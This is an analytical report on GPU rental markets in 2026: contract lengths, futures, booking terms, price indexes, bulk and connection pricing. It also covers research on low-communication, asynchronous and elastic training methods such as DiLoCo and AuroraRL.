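For at least most of 2026, GPUs did not lose value quickly, contrary to the assumption behind the usual argument for long contracts, and old GPUs rented for more than they had in January. In August CoreWeave's chief executive described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). A provider with idle GPUs could probably have found a new customer easily, and one that had locked in a low price for four years was forgoing higher rent.

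GPUs also seem to last longer than sceptics expected. In 2023 Patel and Nishball dismissed CoreWeave's talk of eight-year lifecycles as "utter nonsense". The A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, still had an active rental market in late 2026, so a life of six years no longer looks far-fetched. That would cut the break-even price in the example from $2.30 to $1.81, and eight years would cut it to $1.57. (An old GPU has to earn more than its running costs, though, and repairs may rise with age.)

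Some lenders have accepted more of this risk. A $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave closed in August 2026 lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The repayment schedule isn't public, but if payments were equal and interest were 10%, 46% of such a loan would still be outstanding when the average contract ended. Repaying the rest would depend on a new contract or on CoreWeave's other income.

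Long commitments may persist in a strong market partly because customers want them too. When GPUs are scarce, a developer signs for five years to make sure of getting any, so the contract's length is weak evidence of the provider's fears. But even when prices are rising, providers have to borrow before they earn, and lenders judge a five-year loan by more than one good year. CoreWeave's bond yields rose to 15% and then 18% in the same year that old GPUs gained value, and by the end of that year some servers were going unsold.

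### Futures and private guarantees

Oil producers can protect themselves against a fall in prices by selling futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later month. The exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on 5 October 2026 for the rental prices of NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs (Dina, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, 2026). Each contract would correspond to one month's rental cost, based on an index of hourly prices from the data firm Silicon Data (财联社, *AI算力开启金融化时代*, 2026, a Chinese news report).

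The launch missed its date because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, had not yet approved it, according to Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. In August, CME's chief executive had already complained that Kalshi, a prediction market, was offering a similar product while CME's was stuck in a long review, according to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for their own compute futures in mid-November, according to *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026).

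Approved futures would cover only part of a provider's risk. Suppose a provider will have 1,000 H100s free next March and sells futures at $2.50 an hour. If the index falls to $2.00, the provider gains 50 cents on the futures and rents out the GPUs for $2.00, so it still gets $2.50. If it finds no tenant, it gets only the 50 cents. The futures would also track a standard price per GPU, which may move differently from the rent for 6,000 connected GPUs.

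GPU futures are harder to price than oil futures. A trader who thinks next year's oil is too expensive can buy oil now, store it and sell it for delivery next year, which keeps the two prices in line. GPU-hours can't be stored, so the usual link between present and future prices doesn't carry over to computing, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Silicon Data publishes estimates of rental prices up to 36 months ahead, but CoreWeave's average contract is two years longer than that.

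NVIDIA has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use through 2032, in a deal valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This gives CoreWeave some protection against empty GPUs, but the sum is less than 5% of its later backlog, so it would not replace several large tenants. NVIDIA's own sales would also suffer in any slump that left many of CoreWeave's GPUs empty. Most providers have no such guarantee from their chip supplier, so their main protection against an empty cluster is still a long contract with a solvent tenant.

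## What do renters pay for size, connection and short notice?

The sample run of 6,000 GPUs for three weeks is too big for the online booking calendars, since Amazon's allows at most 2,048 GPUs and Google's 640 per request. Customers who want more have to negotiate private contracts, so most public evidence on prices comes from smaller clusters. That evidence suggests that short notice adds a lot to the price, that larger orders have usually received a discount, and that a faster network adds little to the price of a GPU-hour. In late November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is now a large provider of rented compute, said that big connected clusters were becoming more expensive.

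### Ways to book a cluster

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, calls its dated bookings Capacity Blocks and lists their limits in *Capacity Blocks for ML* and *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. Google Cloud lists the limits on its own dated bookings in *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. CoreWeave sells "Flex Reservations" alongside ordinary contracts. SF Compute accepts anything from one node for an hour to thousands of nodes for several years, at the market rate, according to its *Supercomputers you can sublease*.

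| | Largest booking | Length | Notice | If plans change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year contract | Negotiated | Usually two to five years | Negotiated | Customer normally pays for the full term |
| Amazon Capacity Blocks | 512 GPUs per block, 2,048 in all | 1 to 14 days, or whole weeks up to 26 | 30 minutes to 8 weeks | No cancelling, moving or splitting |
| Google calendar mode | 640 GPUs per request | 1 to 90 days | At least 87 hours | Can cancel more than 30 days ahead, or within 24 hours of approval if the start is at least 4 days away |
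| CoreWeave Flex | Negotiated | Fixed term | Negotiated | Customer pays a holding fee throughout |
| SF Compute | Thousands of nodes | One hour to several years | Depends on what is for sale | Customer can resell unused time |

Suppose a developer wants 2,048 GPUs for 60 days. That is AWS's limit, but it would take four blocks, and AWS promises to place servers close together only within a block. Longer bookings also come in whole weeks, so the developer would have to take 56 or 63 days. At Google, the developer would need four requests, three for 640 GPUs and one for 128. Google packs the machines in each request densely and answers within a minute. But if the zone filled up after the third request, the developer would hold 1,920 GPUs and have to shrink the run or cancel within a day.

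The two companies also divide the risk of a price change differently. Amazon takes the whole payment at booking, at that day's rate, while Google charges from the start date, at whatever price then applies. When Amazon raised its prices in July 2026, a customer who had booked in June for an August start kept the old price. Under Google's terms, that customer would have paid any increase made before the start date.

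A Flex Reservation separates holding GPUs from using them. In CoreWeave's example, a customer reserves a peak of 200 GPUs, pays a low holding rate on all of them around the clock, and adds a usage rate for those it is running. CoreWeave quotes the rates only through its sales staff. The cost works out as

price per GPU-hour used = holding rate ÷ share of hours used + usage rate

At illustrative rates of $1.50 an hour to hold a GPU and another $3.00 an hour to use it, a Flex customer that used its GPUs half the time would pay $6.00 per GPU for each hour of use, compared with $8.00 under an ordinary reservation at $4.00 an hour. A Flex customer with a one-year term and a single 60-day run would pay $12.13 for each hour of use, because it would also pay to hold the GPUs for ten idle months. Flex therefore suits a company with repeated swings in demand better than a small laboratory with one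 model to train.

### The price of short notice

List prices for the same chip, NVIDIA's B200, range from about $4 to $14 per GPU-hour depending on the terms. The prices below come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing*, an earlier Google Cloud price list, and CoreWeave's current price list.

| Provider and terms | Date of price (2026) | B200, per GPU-hour |
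|---|---|---|
| Google, spot | May | $4.28 |
| CoreWeave, spot | December | $5.01 |
| Google, three-year commitment | May | $7.09 |
| Google, flex-start | September | $8.06 |
| Google, one-year commitment | May | $11.12 |
| Google, calendar mode | September | $11.28 |
| Amazon, Capacity Block | July | $12.36 |
| CoreWeave, on-demand | December | $14.38 |

Price comparisons within one provider are more reliable than comparisons between providers, because prices changed so much during the year. CoreWeave's on-demand B200 cost $8.60 until about September, less than a calendar booking at Google.

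At Google, GPUs with a fixed start date cost 40% more than under flex-start, where the customer waits until GPUs come free. The markup is probably for a guaranteed date on scarce chips rather than for dense placement, because Google adds the same 40% for its own TPU chips, which it places close together only where it can, and just 7% for a CPU machine that it packs as densely as the GPUs.

At list prices, Google's one-year commitment cost 1.4% less than its calendar price, while its three-year commitment cost 37% less. A large customer can expect to negotiate.

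Google doesn't offer B200s on demand. H100 prices show more clearly what customers used to pay to rent without notice. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the middle half of on-demand H100 prices in January 2026 ran from $2.20 to $3.00, and the middle half of contract prices from $1.50 to $2.05. At the midpoints of those ranges, renting without a commitment cost 46% more. From February, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out, so a customer who hadn't booked ahead might not get any even at a higher price.

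### A 60-day booking or a one-year contract?

A developer that needs a cluster for 60 days could also sign a one-year contract and sublet the remaining time. For the 2,048 GPUs in the earlier example, illustrative prices are $6.00 per GPU-hour for a 60-day booking and $4.00 for a one-year contract.

60-day booking: 2,048 GPUs × 1,440 hours × $6.00 = $17.7 million

One-year contract: 2,048 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $4.00 = $71.8 million

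The contract costs $54.1 million more and leaves the developer with 305 days, or 15.0 million GPU-hours, to resell. The two choices cost the same if the developer earns an average of about $3.61 for each of those GPU-hours. If subtenants pay $4.00, the developer has to sell 90% of the hours to break even.

The general formula is easier to read if it starts from the contract price. Let S be the short-term price, P the contract price, d the number of days needed and D the length of the contract:

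break-even resale price = P − (S − P) × d ÷ (D − d)

In the example, the contract saves the developer $2.00 an hour for 60 days. That saving equals 39 cents an hour over the other 305 days, which is the most the developer can afford to lose on resale.

| Average resale income per remaining GPU-hour | One-year contract, compared with the 60-day booking |
|---|---|
| $5.00 | $20.9 million cheaper |
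| $4.00 | $5.9 million cheaper |
| $3.61 | The same |
| $3.00 | $9.1 million dearer |
| $2.00 | $24.1 million dearer |
| Nothing | $54.1 million dearer |

If the developer resells at $4.00, it can leave the cluster empty for 30 of the 305 days and still break even. If a broker takes 5% of the rent, that falls to about two weeks. For a developer that can't resell, signing for the year makes sense only if it needs the GPUs for at least 243 days, or two-thirds of the year, because the contract price is two-thirds of the short-term price.

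The contract also ties up cash. SemiAnalysis puts the typical prepayment on longer contracts at 25%, which would be $17.9 million here, slightly more than the entire bill for the 60-day booking.

The result depends heavily on the gap between S and P. Google lists the B200 at $11.28 for a calendar booking and $11.12 for a one-year commitment, which would put the break-even resale price at $11.08. Even if Google allowed subletting, the developer would have to resell every remaining hour at nearly the full price to break even.

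### Why is a cluster hard to resell?

A resale market has to match buyers with a particular group of connected machines. In the notes for SF Compute's workshop *Design Your Own Compute Market*, each cluster is a rectangle with time along one side and GPUs along the other. In the example, a developer has used its cluster for 60 days and has 2,048 GPUs to sell for the remaining 305 days.

A provider with a large block of GPUs free for ten months can rent it all to one customer or split it up. Few companies want that many GPUs for that long. Smaller pieces are easier to rent, but if one customer holds a few nodes through March, nobody else can rent the full cluster in March. The same fragmentation occurs in job scheduling, but a provider usually can't move a paying customer.

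One workshop participant observed that a thousand H100s in one cluster have a different value from one H100 in each of a thousand clusters. A group compared the problem to trading land, where adjacent plots are worth more together. Clusters also differ in their networks, storage and processors, so a buyer can't treat two offers of "1,000 H100s" as interchangeable. A grain trader who is short of corn can buy it elsewhere at a higher price, but two compute customers may want the only suitable cluster.

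SF Compute's notes also explain why customers would want such a market. A developer might rent 25,000 H100s for a month, then find that its training code isn't ready and want to sell back a week. Under Amazon's rules, it would still have to pay for the unused week. For 2,048 GPUs at $6.00 per GPU-hour, each unused day costs about $295,000.

Sellers tend to appear at the same time. In December 2026, The Information reported that some AI start-ups were trying to rent out servers they didn't need, and asked whether developers had overcommitted. A developer that scales back because the market has cooled will be competing with others in the same position. If it had to match the 23% discount that SpaceX was reportedly offering on a large batch of older chips, the cluster in the example would bring in only $3.08 per GPU-hour even when fully let, and the contract would cost $7.9 million more than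 the short booking.

Rising prices have the opposite effect. For most of 2026, a developer that signed early could probably have sublet for more than it paid.

### What the price indexes measure

In early December 2026, a B200 rented for $8.92 an hour on the index from Ornn, a firm that tracks completed rentals, and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's index. Сизов (2026) reports both figures in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. EconoTimes reported $9.52 a week earlier.

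One cause of such gaps is the difference between asking prices and the prices of completed deals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the two in mid-October. An index of completed rentals from neoclouds, which gives more weight to larger volumes, stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100. The median advertised on-demand price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53, or 29% higher. Haggling may explain some of the difference. Some of it probably arises because large customers pay less and count for more in the index.

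SemiAnalysis collects hourly prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces. Its B200 figure is the lowest, even though it gives hyperscalers the most weight and Amazon and Google list bookable B200s at $8 to $12. This may be because much of its hyperscaler data comes from spot rentals, which are far cheaper, as SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices move with the market to fixed price lists.

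Its method also smooths out sudden changes. The software rejects implausible jumps, and when a provider's price is missing for an hour, it reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, it gradually blends in surveys of contract prices. Between January and March 2026, the H100 index slipped from $2.82 to $2.80, while SemiAnalysis' own range for contracts rose by roughly a third, from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70. A customer relying on the index to negotiate a contract would have missed that increase.

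All these figures group rentals by chip. The average price for a B200 can include both a single server rented for an afternoon and hundreds of connected servers rented for a year, so it can't show how much the connection adds to the price.

### The rise of 2026 and the November fall

Renting a GPU became much more expensive in 2026. Amazon raised its Capacity Block prices by about 15% in January (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*) and by about 20% in July (Converge Digest, *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations*, 2026).

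CoreWeave raised its prices later and faster. The prices in a December 2025 copy of its *Instance Pricing* were still current around September 2026, when CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, published a guide to them. By early December 2026, CoreWeave was charging two-thirds more for a B200.

| Price per GPU-hour | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, H200 Capacity Block | $4.33 (until January 2026) | $5.97 (from July) | 38% |
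| H100 contracts, midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range | $1.78 (January) | $2.40 (April) | 35% |
| CoreWeave, H100 on-demand | $6.16 (about September) | $8.07 (December) | 31% |
| CoreWeave, B200 on-demand | $8.60 (about September) | $14.38 (December) | 67% |
| CoreWeave, B200 spot | $4.26 (about September) | $5.01 (December) | 18% |
| Ornn's B200 index | $6.38 (early September) | $8.92 (early December) | 40% |

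CoreWeave's spot price for the B200 rose much less than its on-demand price. The saving for a customer willing to accept interruption grew from 50% to 65% over the autumn.

The sample bill for 6,000 GPUs over three weeks would rise from $15.12 million to $32.8 million at $10.85 per GPU-hour, EconoTimes' late-November price for a B300.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents rose during the year while prices fell for tokens, the unit in which AI companies charge for their models' work. B200 rents rose by 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). Rents may have risen because cheaper tokens led customers to use so many more of them that total demand for GPUs grew.

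Then in November some rents fell. According to Parekh, on Ornn's index the B300 was down 24% from mid-October, while the H200 was down 16% and the B200 about 9% from early November. But EconoTimes reported that the H200 rose 14.7% in the last full week of the month. Both can be true, since a price can fall for three weeks and recover part of the loss in the fourth.

New American rules probably contributed to the fall. They barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres, which freed those chips for other customers. Сизов quotes the head of General Compute, a small neocloud, who estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he called a lot but not enough for an extraordinary glut. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, one gigawatt is about 500,000 GPUs. Ornn's head of markets described the dip as a one-time decrease in on-demand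 rentals, and Silicon Data's head of research had seen no sign of weaker demand.

However, more supply is coming. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, The Information reported. A customer who signed a one-year contract in December 2026 and planned to sublet the compute would have to find tenants while the 2027 chips were arriving.

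### Do connected clusters cost more per GPU?

AWS lists H100s in its main American regions at $5.19 per GPU, whether the customer books one or a server of eight. Google lists two H100 machines with the same number of GPUs and the same processors, memory and disk space. The "mega" version has a faster network and costs 5% more under flex-start and 6% more in calendar mode.

NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks link their GPUs more tightly than any other machine on these lists, but they can cost less per GPU. Amazon charges $10.58 for each B200 in a rack and $12.36 for one in an ordinary eight-GPU server. At CoreWeave, a GPU in a rack cost 22% more than one in a B200 server until about September, but 4% less by December, because server prices rose faster. Prices depend on demand as well as engineering, and fewer customers can use Amazon's racks because it rents them only in halves or wholes and from one location,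 near Dallas.

These comparisons cover only single servers or single racks. A training run needs hundreds of them on one network, and the public evidence at that scale comes mainly from SpaceX.

In late November SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese news brief about the report, adds that the new price was close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid. If large customers' rates had not changed, small customers had been paying 25–55% more than large ones before the cut.

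This price gap looks more like an ordinary bulk discount than the discount large customers often get for committing longer. Either side can end SpaceX's leases with Anthropic, Google and others on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. A bulk discount makes sense for SpaceX, which would otherwise have to find hundreds of small customers.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, compared with $6.53 in the current market. At $5, SpaceX would lose about $6 million in rent for each day they went unrented. The lower price could reflect a bulk discount, an expectation that H200s will be worth less by then, or both. The offer shows no sign of a premium for renting 50,000 GPUs together, though the report doesn't make clear how well connected they are.

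Musk described the market differently on 28 November, a few days after the SemiAnalysis report. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he wrote that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, but that some tightly connected clusters had become significantly more expensive and SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. He and SemiAnalysis agree about small clusters. The claim about large connected ones rests only on his statement, and he had a reason to reassure both customers and shareholders.

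In any case, a rising average would be weak evidence that prices had gone up, because the average also depends on which GPUs are rented. Suppose a provider rents out 50,000 old GPUs at $5 and 50,000 new ones at $11, for an average of $8. If the customer renting the old ones leaves, the average for the GPUs still rented rises to $11, even though no price has gone up and the provider earns less.

Records of completed deals would be better evidence. Ornn's index, which is based on such records, shows the B300's rental price falling 24% from mid-October. The B300 is among the newest chips for rent and a natural choice for a large training cluster, so the fall casts some doubt on Musk's claim. It doesn't refute the claim, because the index figure doesn't separate large clusters from small ones, and the fall could have come entirely from small rentals.

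A bulk discount and a premium for connection can also exist together and hide each other:

price per GPU-hour = base price × (1 + connection premium) × (1 − bulk discount)

If an unconnected server costs $12.00 per GPU-hour, a training network adds 15%, and a large customer gets 20% off the total, that customer pays $11.04 per GPU-hour for connected servers. This is less than the price of the unconnected server, so a simple comparison would suggest that the connection has zero or negative value.

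If large clusters then become scarce and the provider cuts the discount to 5%, the price rises 19% to $13.11 for the customers Musk described, even though the premium for connection hasn't changed. Separating the discount from the premium would require comparing deals for the same chip, signed in the same month for the same length of time, in which some customers rented thousands of GPUs on one network and others rented as many in scattered servers.

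## Can training run on scattered or interruptible GPUs?

In December 2026, CoreWeave charged $5.01 an hour for a B200 that it could take back at any moment and $14.38 for one it couldn't. An ordinary pretraining run can hardly use the cheaper kind, because it needs all its GPUs at once, on one fast network, and stops if it loses one.

Researchers have tried to relax each of these requirements. Groups of GPUs can exchange results less often, parts of the work can proceed without waiting for each other, and the number of GPUs can change during a run.

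### Exchanging results less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", trains one model on several groups of GPUs with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the method:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters and its own share of the training data.
2. Each group takes H ordinary training steps without contacting the others. These are the "inner" steps, and H is typically in the hundreds.
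3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which gives its total change over the H steps.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" step applies the average to the shared parameters. It uses momentum, which carries part of the previous updates forward.
6. Every group copies the new shared parameters, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 steps it is 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in another. It fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so plain averaging would set it to 0.92. Momentum may move it further.

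A follow-up paper, *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), recommends keeping each group's GPUs together on a fast network. DiLoCo therefore replaces one large connected cluster with several smaller ones.

The saving in data is simple to calculate. Over N steps, a group that exchanges at every step sends its gradients N times, and one that exchanges every H steps sends its changes N/H times. If a step takes S seconds and an exchange takes C, and the GPUs wait during the exchange, then

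share of time spent training = HS ÷ (HS + C)

For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, each group sends 140 gigabytes per exchange, which takes about 19 minutes on a link of one gigabit a second. The table assumes 20-second steps and counts only the data a group sends.

| Exchange | Data sent per group in 10,000 steps | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,400 terabytes | 2% |
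| Every 30 steps | 47 terabytes | 35% |
| Every 500 steps | 2.8 terabytes | 90% |

When groups wait longer between exchanges, their models drift further apart, and averaging very different models works less well. In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters in eight groups, which exchanged results every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a synchronous run with the same data and computing. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. These models were all very small, however, with at most 400 million parameters.

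A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times instead of sending the whole model at once. The GPUs can continue training while the data travels.

### How large are the runs over the internet?

The largest such run by early 2026 was Covenant-72B, which participants anywhere could join if they had at least eight B200 GPUs (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Pluralis-8B had much lower hardware requirements, and most of its contributors had consumer GPUs and internet connections (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*).

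The last column of the table estimates the total arithmetic in each run by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | GPUs | Reported efficiency | Arithmetic, in 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | Computing 82% of the time | 6 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 160 B200s with all 20 places filled | Computing 94.5% of the time | 48 |
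| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes in total, mostly consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power | 2.6 |

Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded each to two bits. According to Lidin and colleagues, this reduced the data by a factor of more than 146. Each participant stored what it left out and carried most of it over to the next round.

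That factor is relative to 32-bit values. Relative to the 16-bit values in the earlier example, it would be about 73, which would still raise the share of time spent training from 35% to about 98% with an exchange every 30 steps.

The paper's network speeds are harder to reconcile with the 70 seconds. It lists limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. With its compression settings, each participant would need more than two minutes to upload about two gigabytes per round and another ten minutes to download the results of 19 others. Participants would be computing only about 62% of the time. The reported time fits much better if the speeds are in megabytes a second, eight times as fast, which is ordinary for a data centre but rare for a home.

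Some of the computing was also wasted. An average of 24.4 participants submitted results in each round, but only 16.9 had theirs included in the model, so 31% contributed nothing to it. The organisers kept extra participants to quickly replace any who left, and they rejected work that looked poor or copied.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%. Two models of similar size trained on ordinary clusters, LLaMA-2-70B and K2, scored 65.6% and 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant scored 80.6% and the others 84.3% and 82.9%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2 on nearly twice as much. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. The result suggests that training over the internet can produce a decent large model, but it can't show how much the method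 reduces quality.

Pluralis-8B allows a better comparison because Avraham and colleagues also trained a centralised reference model. The internet-trained model's error stayed close to the reference model's throughout the 40-day run, although nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times.

The system divided the model's layers into seven stages, each held by several nodes, so no contributor had to hold the whole model. A coordinating program sent text through one node in each stage and avoided failed nodes. Compression cut the traffic between stages to about a hundredth of its uncompressed size. Nodes holding the same stage averaged a small part of their parameters from time to time, without stopping work.

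The Pluralis-8B pool was small, however, and processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Based on the reported efficiency and the H100's peak speed, about 26 H100s in a data centre would have matched the entire network. Renting them for 40 days would have cost roughly $70,000 at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 per GPU-hour.

### Letting groups run out of step

In DiLoCo, the groups still wait for the slowest one whenever they exchange results. Meta's recovery method drops a broken group and continues without it, but still keeps the remaining groups synchronized. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google, removes the wait for the slowest group.

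Each group, or "learner", trains continuously at its own speed. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, holds the shared parameters. At each step it collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the learners that are ready, merges their changes and sends back the result. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner breaks down, the others continue, and it copies up-to-date parameters when it returns.

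The syncer could go ahead as soon as one learner is ready, but the model then learns less from each exchange. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested this with eight learners on two types of Google chip, the slowest of which trailed the fastest by at least 18%:

| When the syncer goes ahead | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight learners are ready | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
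| When one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| When one is ready, after a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait fits into time when the learners are busy anyway, so it costs nothing and recovers nearly all the lost quality.

Without hardware faults, Decoupled DiLoCo matched the quality of synchronous training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token. This is the most careful evidence available on quality, since both methods were used to train the same models on the same data. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the team reports that the gap between the methods narrows as models grow.

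The team also simulated hardware failures. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, goodput was 88% with eight learners and 58% for synchronous training that could drop broken parts and continue. The two methods had almost the same test scores. With 150,000 chips, the goodput gap was smaller, at 98% versus 88%.

One failure per chip per year is about three to ten times the rate on the Meta, Reflection and 504-GPU clusters described earlier. At those clusters' rates, the gain on 150,000 chips would be even smaller. But the simulation assumes that synchronous training recovers in tens of seconds. Meta's large clusters take about ten minutes, and slower recovery makes decoupling more valuable.

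### Why can reinforcement learning separate its work?

Pretraining has to combine the gradients from all its GPUs, but in reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate attempts at a problem don't need to communicate with one another. Each attempt is independent, and the text they send back to the training GPUs is small. The training GPUs can also use attempts by a slightly older version of the model, so the generating GPUs can start the next set of attempts while the model is still being trained on the last.

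The large transfer goes the other way, because the generating GPUs need the updated parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. According to *AuroraRL*, sending it takes 1.3 seconds over a data-centre network at 100 gigabits a second and 128 seconds at one gigabit a second. Generating a set of attempts takes about 45 seconds, so on the slow link the GPUs would wait for most of each cycle. They could keep using old parameters for several rounds, but their attempts would then come from an increasingly outdated model, which can harm training.

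AuroraRL's design starts from the observation that a step of reinforcement learning changes only about 1% of the numbers in the copy that generates attempts. The steps are tiny, and that copy stores each number in just 16 bits, so most changes disappear in rounding. The system works as follows:

1. The training pool compares the new 16-bit copy with the previous one and lists only the numbers that differ, with their positions.
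2. It sends the list over several connections at once while the generating GPUs are still working. In each region, one machine receives the list and passes it on to the others.
3. Each generating GPU applies the changes, which gives it an exact copy of the new model.
4. The scheduler gives faster machines more problems. It also sets a time limit for each batch, and if a machine disappears, another takes over its work.

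For the 8-billion-parameter model, the list was 79 times smaller than the full set of parameters, so it would take under two seconds to send at one gigabit a second. In tests on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, sending the list gave 2.4 to 9.5 times the throughput of sending every parameter.

The researchers compared prices for 16 GPUs:

| Arrangement | Price per hour | Minimum rental |
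|---|---|---|
| 16 connected H100s at Amazon | $32 | 24 hours |
| 16 connected H100s at Lambda | $38 | One week |
| Eight H100s at each of two providers | $27 | One hour |
| Eight H100s and eight A100s at two providers | $26 | One hour |
| 16 connected H100s at Google, spot | About $64 | One hour |

Two separate servers cost 16% less than Amazon's connected pair. After accounting for speed, AuroraRL got 1.21 to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar. A shorter commitment can matter more than the hourly price. A 48-hour experiment would cost about $1,300 on the two separate servers and $6,400 at Lambda, which bills for a week. Google's full price was $176 an hour, so its spot price was the highest in the table even after a large discount.

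Larger developers spread training out for other reasons. The software company Cursor used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors in four others for the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, its coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters. According to *AuroraRL*, no single region had room for the GPUs for training, the GPUs for generating output and the hundreds of thousands of simulated computers on which the model practised. Using several regions also let training continue through partial outages.

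A training run can still be large and expensive even if its GPUs don't have to work in lockstep. Reflection AI used 10,500 GB300 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, which was fully asynchronous and generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If all the GPUs were in use throughout, the run took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's pretraining. At the sample price of $5.00 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $35 million.

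### Changing the number of GPUs during a run

An "elastic" job can gain or lose GPUs without starting over. A developer could expand the job when prices are low, or keep it running when a provider takes back spot machines. On Alibaba's shared cluster, the jobs that used interruptible capacity this way were mostly batch inference.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BOA Constrictor*, studied elastic training on Amazon's cloud. They start from the fact that each extra GPU speeds up a job by less than the one before. If k GPUs train s(k) times as fast as one, the job finishes in 1/s(k) of the time but uses

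k ÷ s(k)

times as many GPU-hours. If 64 GPUs are 40 times as fast as one, for example, the job costs 60% more. Their scheduler decides how many GPUs each job should get to finish as early as possible within a monthly budget. In tests on Amazon, it reduced the average time to finish a job by a factor of up to 1.6, compared with earlier schedulers on the same budget.

Each time the job changes size, it wastes some GPU time saving its progress, setting up the new machines and loading its data. In the study, a newly rented node took about two minutes to become useful, which hardly matters if changes are hours apart. However, the study used on-demand machines, which run until the customer releases them. Its calculations also rely on the provider always having as many machines as the customer wants, which is not the case for thousands of connected GPUs.

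Decoupled DiLoCo tested temporary capacity more directly, though in a simulation. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on four permanent learners, while extra learners joined and left as if on a day-night cycle. Every run used the same total compute.

| Extra capacity, when available | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time, synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 |
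| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Small amounts of extra capacity slowed synchronous training because bringing in new machines and exchanging gradients over longer distances took time. Decoupled DiLoCo trained faster in every case, without losing quality. But its times exactly match a calculation that assumes machines join and leave with no overhead. With 300% extra capacity for half the work, for instance, training takes 0.5 + 0.5/4, or about 0.62 of the normal time. The test is therefore good evidence that training can use temporary machines without harming the model, but weak evidence of how much work real interruptions would destroy.

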